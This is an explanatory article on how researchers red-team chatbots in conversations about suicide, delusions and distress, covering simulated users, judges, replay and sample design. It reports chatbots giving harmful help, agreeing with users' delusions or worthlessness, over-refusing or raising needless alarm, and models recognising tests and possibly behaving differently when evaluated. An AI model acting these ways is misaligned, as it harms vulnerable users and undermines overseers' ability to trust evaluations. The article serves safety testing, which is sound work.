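# Red-teaming chatbots in sensitive conversations: session length, escalation, sampling and sample size

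## What is tested, and the three questions a test can answer

People talk to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about suicidal thoughts, delusions, eating disorders and loneliness. Researchers, advocacy groups and the companies themselves test how the chatbots respond. Much of this testing concerns a weakness that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described on 26 August 2025 in *Helping people when they need it most*. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In the company's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent and then, many messages later, give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

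OpenAI claimed only that this can happen. It gave no figure for how often, and it did not define "long" or compare ChatGPT with other chatbots. A test could investigate any of these, and each needs a different design.

A *sensitive conversation* is one in which the user shows signs of suicidality, self-harm, psychosis, mania, an eating disorder or unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. *Red-teaming* means deliberately trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses. A *turn* is one user message and the chatbot's reply. Some studies count single messages instead, so a 20-message conversation in those studies has ten turns. A *session* is one continuous conversation, and a user may have many, with or without memory carried between them. The *context* is the earlier text the model receives with the newest message. OpenAI's example describes a session with very many turns and therefore a very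 long context.

### One test from start to finish

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots in conversations with imaginary teenagers aged 13 to 17. Its procedure has the same parts as most such tests.

A *scenario* is one combination of user, situation and request. To create one, a clinician fills in a form with the teenager's age and history, the other people involved, the support available and what the teenager wants from the chat. The clinician also writes the opening message, lists facts that could come out later and describes what a safe reply should contain. A second clinician checks that the wording and the level of risk sound realistic.

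The scenario then becomes instructions for a *simulated user*, a language model that plays a person with a given condition, history and aim. It receives the opening message and a series of checkpoints, and writes each new message based on the current checkpoint and the chatbot's last reply. Each execution of the scenario, called a *run*, lasts up to 20 turns.

Finally, the *judge* is a language model that scores replies or conversations against a written rubric. The rubric here had 22 criteria, and the judge marked each one as not applicable to the conversation, passed, partly passed or failed. A *failure* is a reply or conversation that breaks a criterion written before the test. The criteria are written first because a tester who decides what counts as bad after reading the transcripts can nearly always find something.

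Mock and colleagues' main result was a failure rate of 43.3%, which fell to 24.9% when they added an instruction telling the chatbot that the user was a teenager and that safety came first. A *failure rate* is the share of a stated set that are failures. Mock and colleagues had split their 106 scenarios into 983 variants, in which the teenager reveals more or less, accepts or declines help, or pushes back on a refusal. They counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any of that scenario's variants. With about nine variants per scenario, that rule raises the figure, so reading 43.3% as the risk per conversation would be badly misleading. When they compared individual conversations without the added instruction, the failure rate across all criteria was 19.9% when the teenager accepted help and 23.7% when the teenager declined it. Those conversations are only part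 of the data, so the counting rule may not explain the whole gap between these rates and 43.3%.

*VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) proposes the same chain for testing how chatbots handle suicide risk: clinician-written personas, a simulated conversation, and a judge with a rubric.

### Can it fail, how often, and which fails more

In an invented test of two chatbots, Alder and Birch, a man writes in his first message that he does not want to be here any more. He chats about ordinary things for 30 turns, then makes a request that would normally be harmless. A chatbot fails if it grants the request without returning to his first message.

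Suppose a tester wants to know whether Alder *can* fail in this way. She plays the man herself and tries whatever looks promising: a longer gap, a change of subject, a joke about the earlier remark. In the 23rd conversation, Alder grants the request. This shows that the failure is possible, and one saved transcript is enough for the developer to start on a fix. She can't infer a failure rate of 1 in 23, because she changed her approach after every attempt and stopped as soon as one worked. If all 23 conversations had gone well, she would know only that those 23 approaches did not work.

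To learn *how often* Alder fails, she has to plan the test in advance. She writes 50 scenarios that vary the man's age, phrasing and request according to a stated plan, runs each one ten times and counts every result, without rewriting scenarios partway through or stopping early. If 30 of the 500 conversations are failures, the failure rate is 6% for those scenarios, at that length, on that version of Alder. To apply that figure to Alder's actual users, she would need evidence that the scenarios resemble them. Fixed scenarios also become less useful over time. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on how to assess chatbots' mental health safety, points out that a published set of prompts loses its value as a test once developers train models on it, and that human red-teaming avoids this problem but takes a lot of labour.

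Testing whether Alder fails *more than Birch* requires a matched design. The tester runs both chatbots through the same 50 scenarios, with the same simulated user, judge, criteria and number of turns, and compares the results scenario by scenario. Collecting 20 openings that broke Alder and trying them on Birch would bias the comparison against Alder, because the tester chose those openings for Alder's failures. Birch might fail on only eight of them and look much safer, but if the tester had spent the same month looking for Birch's weaknesses instead, the result could easily have been reversed.

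Confusion between these designs is common. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe how red-teaming began as a way to get qualitative information about weaknesses and now increasingly produces percentages, which people use to rank systems. They argue that many of these rankings lack support. Saying that 65% is higher than 40% only describes the test results. Concluding that one system is more vulnerable in general requires an inference to cases nobody tested, and concluding that the other is *safer* also assumes that the criterion captures safety. Both conclusions require the two percentages to estimate comparable things. Their analogy for a failure to meet this requirement is a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, a problem that a larger sample would not fix.

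Mental health tests offer close parallels. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) told their simulated users to plan messages likely to cause a safety failure. Each session ended after ten turns, or earlier if the simulated user judged that it had succeeded. The teenagers in SAFE-Teen follow a clinician's plan for up to 20 turns. Weilnhammer and colleagues can compare their nine chatbots because all of them faced the same 30 user profiles under the same rules. Comparing their results with SAFE-Teen's would repeat the survival mistake, because the two tests follow different rules. The nine chatbots' scores also describe behaviour under pressure, which may differ from behaviour with users who are not trying to make the chatbot fail.

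A sound comparison can also leave the frequency of unsafe responses unknown. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that an update had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, on internal tests built from hard cases. OpenAI did not publish the starting rate. If the 50% is relative, safe responses could have risen from 40 in 100 to 60, leaving 40 unsafe, or from 60 in 100 to 90, leaving 10 unsafe.

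### Why the same message gets different replies

Alder's test uses ten runs per scenario because a chatbot can answer the same message well one day and badly the next, even if nobody has changed it. A language model writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A different draw early on can change the rest of the reply. A setting called *temperature* controls how likely the software is to draw less probable tokens. At zero, it always takes the most probable one.

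Even then, replies can differ. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this to changes in how busy the server is. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which numbers are added. The order can change the result because computers store numbers to limited precision. For example, adding 0.1 to a huge number and then subtracting the huge number gives 0, instead of the 0.1 you get by subtracting first. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally probable.

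How much this matters depends on the message. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small models 20 times each, varying the temperature and the random seed. Depending on the model, responses to 18% to 28% of the requests changed at least once between refusing, partly complying and complying. Responses to requests about self-harm changed least, but there were only 15 such requests, and none followed an earlier conversation.

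A chatbot may answer a less clear-cut message directly in some runs and not in others. Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, sent 30 suicide-related questions to five chatbots, 100 times by each of the two routes. In about three quarters of the 300 combinations of question, chatbot and route, the chatbot answered directly either every time or never. But in one message, a user who felt out of options asked for the chatbot's opinion on suicide, and OpenAI's model answered directly in 43 of 100 runs by one route and 34 of 100 by the other. A tester who sent that message only once would have recorded a largely chance result as if it were the chatbot's consistent behaviour.

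In a long session, variation between runs compounds, because a different reply at turn 3 draws a different user message at turn 4. Weilnhammer and colleagues therefore ran every combination of profile and chatbot three times. Mock and colleagues instead ran slightly less than one conversation, on average, for each combination of variant, chatbot and set of instructions. Their design suits estimating an average over many scenarios, but it provides little evidence about any single scenario.

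### The model and the product

The two routes in the study by Cantor and colleagues were the consumer app and the *API* (application programming interface), through which programmers send text straight to a model. An app adds several things to the model, and a test of the bare model would miss them all. The company usually places a *system prompt*, a block of standing instructions, ahead of the user's first message. The app may also carry over memories from earlier sessions. Separate small models called *classifiers* may scan the conversation and block a reply or trigger an alert. In an August 2025 statement, OpenAI mentioned classifiers that block unsafe replies, and nudges to take a break during very long sessions. It has since added "safety summaries", short notes on earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in a later session. Anthropic, which makes Claude, runs a classifier on Claude.ai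 that scans for signs of suicide or self-harm risk and triggers a banner pointing to human support.

Across all questions, Cantor and colleagues counted direct answers in 77.4% of replies through the API and 62.2% through the apps. The gap was widest for questions that clinicians had rated as high-risk, with 80.1% through the API and 48.4% through the apps. The apps were generally more guarded, though Google's Gemini answered directly slightly more often in its app than through the API. When a user with suicidal thoughts simply asked for advice, xAI's Grok answered directly in all 100 runs through the API and in none of 100 through the app. It is hard to call the app's behavior an improvement, even if its replies included a link to support. They may have, since redirection alone did not count as a direct answer.

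A system prompt alone can make a large difference, as it did in SAFE-Teen, where it produced the drop from 43.3% to 24.9%. Anthropic reported that its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had got worse in some respects at discussing suicide and self-harm, and that changes to the Claude.ai system prompt had largely fixed the problem. A developer who builds a companion app on the same model through the API does not get those changes automatically.

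Added layers can fail in their own ways. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool with a patient who reported suicidal thoughts, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. The crisis banner appeared in 16 of 16 replies. When they added normal laboratory results to the same patient's message, the banner appeared in none of 16, a failure that only a test of the product could have found.

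Testing the product has its own drawbacks, because companies update apps without notice and outsiders cannot see every layer. Weilnhammer and colleagues used APIs for control and repeatability, and list the missing system prompts, safety software and memory as a limitation. Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that rates technology for families, tested Claude through the app and the website, on free and paid accounts, with memory on and off. Its findings are closer to what a teenager would encounter, but harder for others to reproduce a few months later.

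### Failures in both directions

Besides giving harmful help, as in OpenAI's example, a chatbot can do harm by agreeing with the user. OpenAI's August 2025 statement described a user who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and says he can drive around the clock. A chatbot that responds with friendly curiosity may strengthen that belief. A chatbot can also say nothing objectionable but leave out something the user needs. *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, a study of replies to escalating suicide risk, lists several such omissions, including missing the signal, avoiding a direct question about safety and offering generic coping advice to someone who needs immediate help from a person. Replies that fail in any of these ways can still sound compassionate.

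The same fix can affect harmful help and omission differently. In SAFE-Teen, the added instruction cut failures over emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, while failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. A rubric that covers only harmful content would have recorded the improvement and missed the failures to respond. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own scoring. A conversation is labelled "Green" when the judge finds no harmful behaviour, which does not mean that the user got adequate support.

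Chatbots can also fail by being too cautious, which includes raising needless alarm. Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, review evidence of chatbots refusing to explain what suicide is, and of adults in crisis who found a referral to a hotline distressing. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents*, another review, cites work in which safety features hurt users by ending a supportive conversation at a critical moment. According to the review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, recommended hospital for every veteran in one set of cases, however urgent or mild. The same system can be too cautious in some cases and not cautious enough in others. Across general medicine, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health underrated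 the urgency of 33 of 64 emergency cases and overrated that of 83 of 128 cases that needed no doctor.

A chatbot that answered every message with only a hotline number would score perfectly on a test that counts only harmful help. To catch this, a test needs scenarios where the right reply is ordinary help, and criteria that count a refusal there as a failure. The percentages from Cantor and colleagues are not failure rates, as they caution, because a direct answer can be dangerous when the question is about lethality and right when someone is asking for help.

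## Producing the user's side of the conversation

A tester can write all the user's messages in advance, ask people to play the user, or have a language model play the user. The tester can also use *replay*, which means taking the opening of an existing conversation and scoring only the chatbot's next reply.

The methods differ mainly in how much the user's side can react to the chatbot. If it reacts freely, two chatbots soon end up in different conversations, and it's hard to tell whether one did worse or just had a harder conversation. With a fixed script, both chatbots get identical messages, but the conversation stops making sense as soon as one of them asks a question.

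### Fixed prompts

The cheapest way to test chatbots is to send each one the same messages, whatever it replies. Sending another thousand messages costs very little. Cantor and colleagues used this method in their 2026 comparison of apps and APIs, asking all five chatbots the same 30 questions about suicide. Apart from chance variation between runs, any difference in the replies must come from the chatbots.

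A tester can also write a whole series of messages in advance. *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses* used 12 series of five messages each. Eight moved from general distress to acute suicide risk, and four described severe distress without any suicidal intent. The researchers wrote each message to make sense on its own, so that none depended on a question from the chatbot. Even so, when a chatbot asked whether the user was safe, the next message ignored the question. A fixed series also can't capture how a real user might have revealed more after a kind question or stopped writing after an alarming one.

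Single prompts can also give false reassurance, because a chatbot that responds well to explicit crisis messages may still miss indirect ones. In *TherapyProbe*, Chandra, Navneet and Zhang (2026) sent 50 direct crisis messages to three open-source mental health chatbots, which supplied suitable crisis resources in 92%, 88% and 85% of cases. All three missed rising suicide risk in longer conversations where a simulated user only hinted at it. Length may not explain these failures, since the chatbots might have missed the same hints in a single message. The testing software was searching for failures, so the 67 distinct failing paths it found don't give a failure rate.

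### People playing a role

A person playing the user from a written brief can respond to whatever the chatbot says. The brief is the same for every chatbot, but people differ in their wording, their pace and the order in which they reveal facts. A fair comparison therefore needs many people per chatbot to average out these differences.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effort involved in using human participants. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios, none of them about mental health. They randomly assigned participants to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever sources they would normally use at home. Paying participants £2.25 each cost only about £2,900 in total, but the study also required seven doctors to write and check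 the scenarios, ethics approval and almost eight weeks of data collection.

*MHSafeEval* (2026) tests chatbots with simulated users and points out that this avoids the psychological harm the experiment could cause human subjects. It would be hard to justify ethically putting suicidal people in front of a chatbot to see whether it fails.

People who role-play avoid most of that risk, but the conversation doesn't affect them as it would affect someone in crisis. Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* that human role-players therefore cannot reveal harm that builds up slowly and appears after a session. The objection is fair, but it applies at least as strongly to their own alternative, a language model playing the patient.

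Volunteers can also talk as themselves. One dataset in *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) comes from 110 participants who chatted weekly for four weeks with a GPT-4.1 chatbot that remembered earlier sessions. Their reactions are real, but the researchers couldn't control whether or when a participant mentioned suicidal thoughts.

### Building a simulated user

A simulated user can be very simple. Bean and colleagues later repeated their experiment with a language model in place of the participants. They instructed it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, gave it the case description and told it not to invent symptoms. More elaborate designs add a personal history, a goal, a way of disclosing information, and hidden states that change during the conversation.

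Steenstra and colleagues built one of the most detailed versions, for people with alcohol use disorder. They started from five types of patient that earlier research had found in a survey of 1,484 people with alcohol dependence. One type is young adults with few other disorders, and another is people with chronic, severe problems. They combined each type with three stages of readiness to change to create 15 patients, each with an age, a job, a family history and a record of past treatment. More common types got more runs, so the young adults, who make up 31.5% of the population, got nine runs per chatbot, and the chronic severe type, at 9.2%, got three.

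Each patient also has ten hidden states on a scale from 1 to 5, including hopelessness, craving and the sense of being a burden. Before every message, the model that plays the patient, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, works through five steps:

1. It interprets the chatbot's last message in the light of the patient's beliefs.
2. It updates the ten numbers.
3. It writes down a reason for the change.
4. It picks a way of coping, such as changing the subject.
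5. It writes the message, which is the only part the chatbot receives.

In the researchers' example, a patient convinced of being beyond help reads advice to give up alcohol completely as an impossible demand, and the patient's hopelessness score rises from 4 to 5. After each session, the model writes a diary of the patient's following week, updates the scores again and determines whether anything bad happened, such as a relapse or a suicide attempt.

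The patients then met six "therapists". Two were versions of ChatGPT, one with minimal instructions and one with detailed instructions in motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for changing. The others were Gemini with the same counselling instructions, the "Psychologist" character on Character.AI, a chatbot instructed to be cruel, and an official booklet about drinking that the patient read in instalments. Each was assigned 30 patients, with four sessions planned per patient and up to 48 turns per session. Only 369 of the 720 planned sessions took place, because many simulated patients dropped out or died by suicide in the weeks between sessions.

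Every patient left the cruel chatbot after one session, so the simulation does react to gross mistreatment. The other results are harder to interpret:

| "Therapist" | Adverse events | Suicides among them |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, minimal instructions | 217 | 3 |
| Gemini, counselling instructions | 262 | 1 |
| Character.AI "Psychologist" | 268 | 4 |
| ChatGPT, counselling instructions | 362 | 1 |
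| Booklet | 489 | 4 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the adverse events in the table after being instructed to role-play the week and choose plausible ones. In these simulations, ChatGPT did much worse with the counselling instructions than without them, and a government leaflet did worse than any of these chatbots. The leaflet's last place may reflect how Gemini writes about a person left alone with a leaflet more than the leaflet's actual effect. The totals also depend on how long patients stayed, since a patient who leaves after one session has fewer weeks in which something can go wrong. There were too few suicides to distinguish between the chatbots.

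The transcripts are better evidence, because they contain what the chatbots wrote. In several Character.AI sessions, the simulated patient described despair through a metaphor, and the chatbot argued using the same metaphor until it was agreeing that the patient was worthless. Steenstra and colleagues rightly treat this as a serious failure, but it is less clear whether it would happen often with people. Nine clinicians and students reviewed a sample of the simulated sessions, and one complained of a "metaphor argument" in which two AIs had got stuck in a loop. Another said that patients in severe states really do talk in metaphors. If the first reviewer is right, some of these failures arise mainly because a language model is on both sides of the conversation.

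In *Do No Harm*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) built simulated counselling clients to try to draw unsafe replies from chatbots. Their software takes each client's profile and manner of speaking from collections of counselling dialogues, none of which are transcripts of real patients' therapy. It then gives the client a harmful aim and presents that aim as part of the client's distress. At each turn, the software drafts several messages, a second model estimates which is most likely to produce an unsafe reply, and the client sends that one. If the chatbot resists, the client tries another approach, adapting its tactics to the chatbot's weaknesses while keeping the same personality.

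The eight models that Xu and colleagues tested failed to refuse in 67% to 88% of cases. These failures include cautious replies, but a second score in the paper makes it possible to separate them, giving 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a cautious reply and 0 for full acceptance. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 refused in 26% of cases and averaged 0.53. Cautious replies account for the other 0.27, so they made up 54% of cases, and full acceptance made up the remaining 20%. A cautious reply may be better than a flat refusal for a client in distress, so GPT-5.1's 74% failure rate is hard to read as a rate of harm. However, a separate judge that looked for particular harms, such as affirming dangerous behaviour, marked 71% as unsafe. Both figures describe behaviour under pressure, since the client sends the most damaging of several drafts at every turn.

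Simulation takes little time or computing power once the software exists. Chandra and colleagues needed about four hours on a single processor for each setup. Mock and colleagues generated 32,555 conversations for SAFE-Teen, far more than any study with human role-players.

### How closely simulated users resemble people

Clinicians who read simulated conversations usually find them believable. The nine reviewers for Steenstra and colleagues gave an average rating of 3.77 out of 5, and 27 clinicians rated the simulated exchanges of Weilnhammer and colleagues 4.15 out of 5. The model that Mock and colleagues chose to play teenagers was rated "very realistic" in 7 of 12 ratings and "mostly realistic" in the other 5, but none of the raters were teenagers. In the study by Xu and colleagues, reviewers preferred the simulated clients in about 27 of 28 comparisons with other attack methods, but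 these comparisons do not show how the clients compare with real patients.

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) argues that judging simulated conversations one at a time can miss patterns that only appear across many of them. For example, each of 100 simulated teenagers might pass as real, even though all 100 write in full sentences and mention their main problem by the third message. *The Average Patient* (2026) found a similar problem with psychiatric questionnaires. Simulated patients answered individual questions differently from real respondents who had the same total score.

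Steenstra and colleagues also had their simulated patients fill in questionnaires, and the hopelessness scores correlated almost perfectly (0.97) with the levels the researchers had written into the model's instructions. This shows that the model follows its instructions, which is necessary, but not whether those instructions describe a real person.

The most direct way to check simulated users is to run the same test with them and with people. Bean and colleagues did this for their ten medical scenarios, running 300 simulated conversations, ten for each scenario and chatbot. The simulated patients picked the right course of action, such as staying at home or calling an ambulance, 57.3% of the time, compared with less than 44.2% for people using the same chatbots. The simulated patients named a relevant medical condition in 60.7% of cases, compared with fewer than 34.5% for people.

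The simulated patients also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, they chose the right course of action either in all ten runs or in none, so the ten runs were much like asking one person ten times.

A simulation that scores too high could still be useful if it showed which scenarios are hard, but this one barely did. With GPT-4o, when simulated patients scored 10 percentage points higher on one scenario than on another, people scored only about 3 points higher. For the other two chatbots, the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. For naming conditions, there was no relationship.

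Part of the explanation is that people leave out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the human conversations closely. In 16 of them, the first message contained only some of the necessary information, and the person supplied more later in only 7 of those 16. People also failed to use good answers. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of the conversations or more, about twice as often as people included one in their final answer. For sensitive conversations, the missing information is the more worrying problem, because a chatbot that does well when a user states the danger clearly may do badly when the user doesn't.

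This result is limited because the study covered general medicine, used models from 2024 and relied on a very simple simulated patient. The human participants were also acting out a scenario. *SimulatorArena* (2025) is more favorable to simulators, concluding that those with detailed user profiles can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people in conversations about practical tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people, also outside mental health, and found the simulators too cooperative, too uniform and lacking in realistic frustration. AI assistants succeeded more often with the simulators than with people.

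Simulated clients in mental health conversations can also be too cooperative. In *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (2026), the simulated clients described their problems sooner and in a more orderly way than human role-players. *PatientAct* (2026) reports that simulated clients commonly disclose too readily and accept a therapist's suggestions without resistance, which inflates the scores of AI therapists.

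SAFE-Teen gives a rough idea of how many failures a test can miss when the user is cooperative. Mock and colleagues ran each conversation until the chatbot suggested outside help, then continued it in two versions, one in which the teenager accepted the suggestion and one in which the teenager declined. Without the added safety instruction, the failure rate for emotional dependence was 17.6 percentage points higher when the teenager declined, and it was higher for 17 of the 18 chatbots. The two versions were identical up to the teenager's response, so that response probably caused the difference. However, the comparison leaves out conversations in which the chatbot never suggested outside help.

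One remedy is to make disclosure depend on trust, as *PatientAct* does. In Chandra and colleagues' design, every simulated user has a level of distress, a level of trust and a readiness to disclose, and all three change with the quality of each reply. A user who gets a dismissive reply becomes more guarded. This is more realistic, but it can make a bad chatbot look better than it is. If the user never feels able to mention suicidal thoughts, the test can't show whether the chatbot would respond to them badly. A test with this kind of user should record how often disclosure happened and, where the scenario called for disclosure, count its absence against the chatbot.

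The simulated user also has to be the same for every chatbot being compared. In early experiments for the *VERA-MH Concept Paper*, Claude Opus talked to a user played by Claude Opus, GPT-5 to one played by GPT-5, and Claude Sonnet to one played by GPT-4. GPT-5 got the most top ratings, but we can't tell how much of its lead came from having an easier user.

### Replaying existing conversations

Replay avoids having to invent a user. The tester cuts off a transcript after one of the user's messages and has each chatbot write the next reply. Every chatbot gets the same history, however long, and each test requires only one new reply. Testers can use a real transcript, or write or simulate one for a situation too rare to find.

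In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI used replay to analyse about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, after removing identifying details. The researchers cut old conversations at random points, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving the user about tool use. They then compared these predictions with the newer model's behaviour in real use. They did this in hindsight for earlier models. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the final predictions after the model's release but before looking at the real figures. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the rate in real use. The predictions are imprecise, but replay covers ordinary conversations, which tests made of deliberately difficult prompts don't.

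Replay tests a chatbot on a history that another chatbot helped produce, so it doesn't measure how often the tested chatbot would reach that point itself. Suppose a tester replays 100 transcripts in which an earlier chatbot spent 20 turns agreeing with a man that his neighbours are spying on him. Of two invented chatbots, Alder keeps agreeing in 20 transcripts and Birch in 30, so Alder looks safer. But suppose that in its own conversations Birch would question the belief early and reach this point in only 10 out of 100, while Alder would reach it in 60. If the replay rates hold in those conversations, Birch would go on agreeing in 3 out of 100 (30% of 10) and Alder in 12 (20% of 60), which reverses the ranking.

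The replay measured how well each chatbot recovers from a bad start. This matters because a user can return to an old chat after the company has changed the model behind it. After a good start, however, in which the earlier chatbot had already asked about suicide and suggested a hotline, a weak chatbot might carry on in the same way and look better than it is.

Williams and colleagues measured the effect of borrowed histories in one case. They gave GPT-5.4 openings from conversations with its predecessor, GPT-5.2, and then from its own conversations. The two rates of each kind of misbehaviour differed by at most a factor of about 2.5. Differences between the test setup and the live product caused much bigger errors, and one behaviour was 21 times as common in real use as they had predicted. So borrowed histories may matter less than feared, at least between two models from the same company.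 A history from a companion app that agrees with everything might distort a more cautious chatbot's results far more.

Replay also stops after one reply, so it can't show how the user would have responded. Williams and colleagues tried simulating further turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates. But they were trying to predict average rates across everyday use, and the extra turns might be necessary to detect failures that develop over a long conversation.

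Finally, good transcripts are hard to get. The OpenAI study excluded Temporary Chats and users who had not allowed the company to use their data, and people may well prefer those settings when they write about suicide. Outside researchers have to rely on public or donated conversations. With WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. *When Chatbots Accommodate* started with 553 conversations donated by users of Replika and Character.AI, who chose what to share. Only 145 remained after the researchers removed very short ones and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity.

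### Real turns or pasted text

A tester who replays a conversation has to decide how to give the chatbot the history. Through an API, the tester can send it as separate turns, with the user's messages and the chatbot's replies in their original order. In a consumer app, it's easier to paste the earlier messages into a single new one. The chatbot may respond differently depending on which method the tester uses.

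*Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses* tested this in the apps for ChatGPT, Gemini and ByteDance's chatbot Doubao. It presented each five-message series in three ways. In the first, each message went alone into a new chat. In the second, a new chat received all the user's messages so far, pasted together, with an instruction to consider everything. In the third, the messages arrived one by one in a continuing chat, as they would from a real user. A chatbot succeeded if it directed the user to suitable real-world help by the deadline experts had set for that series.

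Testing eight suicide-risk series on three chatbots gave 24 attempts in each format. The chatbots acted in time in 10 attempts with isolated messages, 21 with pasted text and 12 with real turns. A tester who used only pasted text would have concluded that these chatbots nearly always act in time, but they did so only half the time in a normal conversation.

The results differed widely between chatbots, though. Out of eight series each, ChatGPT succeeded in one more with real turns than with pasted text, Gemini in three fewer, and Doubao in seven fewer. Most of the average gap therefore comes from Doubao, and with so few series, the result for Gemini could be chance.

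The study also doesn't show why pasting helped. The pasted version put all the warning signs next to each other, left out the chatbot's earlier replies and told the chatbot to take everything into account. Any of these could have raised the score, and the instruction is an obvious candidate because real users don't write one. Pasting may also have increased false alarms. In the series without suicidal intent, the chatbots wrongly identified a suicide risk in 13 of 60 replies to pasted text, 11 of 60 with real turns and 7 of 60 with isolated messages, but these differences are too small to rely on.

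Until someone separates these causes, a score from pasted text can't be used in place of a score from a real session. A tester who has to paste text should at least leave out the extra instruction, and should also run some of the same series as real turns to see how much the scores differ for each chatbot.

### Whether the chatbot recognises a test

All these methods assume that the chatbot treats the test like an ordinary conversation. Williams and colleagues checked how easily a model can tell the two apart by asking GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as real use or tests. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The conventional tests included some from OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. Replayed conversations came much closer to real ones, within a factor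 of 2.6 on all three of the study's measures of test awareness.

Those conventional tests covered coding, mathematics and attempts to provoke deception or cheating, but not mental health conversations. They often contained obvious clues that they were tests, such as exam-style questions. A conversation with a simulated teenager contains fewer of these clues, although an unusually tidy account of a crisis could be one.

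A model that can identify a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted. Williams and colleagues therefore also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. Such statements appeared in 1.2% of samples from one group of alignment tests, 26.8% of samples from another, and 0.018% of real conversations.

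The evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which models that mention a test often behave more safely. It also cites an experiment in which adding such mentions to models' reasoning, or removing them, had at most small effects on their answers. Models may also behave differently in a test without mentioning it, so finding no mention of a test in their written reasoning may prove little.

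*SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. Suspecting a test may not have caused the difference, because the most obviously dangerous tasks might both look like tests and be easier to refuse. In one episode, the model considered the idea that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be the correct answer, but carried out the task anyway.

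The error could go in either direction. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) distinguishes between a model recognising that its surroundings are simulated, which may make it misbehave more than it would in reality, and recognising that someone is testing its safety, which may make it misbehave less. For example, a chatbot that treats a suicidal teenager as a fictional character might play along with things it would challenge if the teenager were real. If it identifies a safety test, it might give textbook crisis advice that it would not give a real teenager.

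A tester can at least check how recognisable the test is by mixing test transcripts with donated real ones and having a model sort them, as Williams and colleagues did. This takes little extra work. If the model separates them easily, the tester should report that result alongside the failure rate.

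## How session length changes the result

A chatbot's failure rate in a ten-turn test may or may not hold at the hundredth turn of a longer conversation, and few tests run long enough to check.

Testers usually report length in turns, but turns can contain very different amounts of text. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on excerpts from the chat logs of people who had experienced delusions. The excerpts used to study one behaviour, summarising what the user has written, averaged 16.7 messages and 3,122 words. Those used to study another, in which the chatbot misrepresents itself as sentient, averaged 18.8 messages but only 1,872 words.

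The relevant unit of session length depends on what goes wrong. The number of words matters if a chatbot misses an early warning because too much text has followed it, while the number of turns matters if every reply is another chance to make a mistake. Hours matter to the user, who may have been awake all night, but a model has no information about elapsed time unless the software supplies it. A tester using an API can get through a hundred turns in minutes, which reproduces the text of an all-night conversation but not the user's lack of sleep.

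A model can also receive only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. The original ChatGPT's window was 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words, while some recent models accept more than a million tokens (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, 2026). When a conversation outgrows the window, its earliest messages no longer reach the model in full. A chatbot that misses a suicidal first message for this reason needs a different fix from one that received the message but didn't respond to it. Testers should therefore record how much of the conversation the model received.

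### Short tests and long conversations

Cantor and colleagues sent single questions, Weilnhammer and colleagues stopped after ten turns, and SAFE-Teen stopped after 20. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) used 12-turn scenarios to test how chatbots respond to growing delusions. Steenstra and colleagues allowed unusually long sessions of up to 48 turns.

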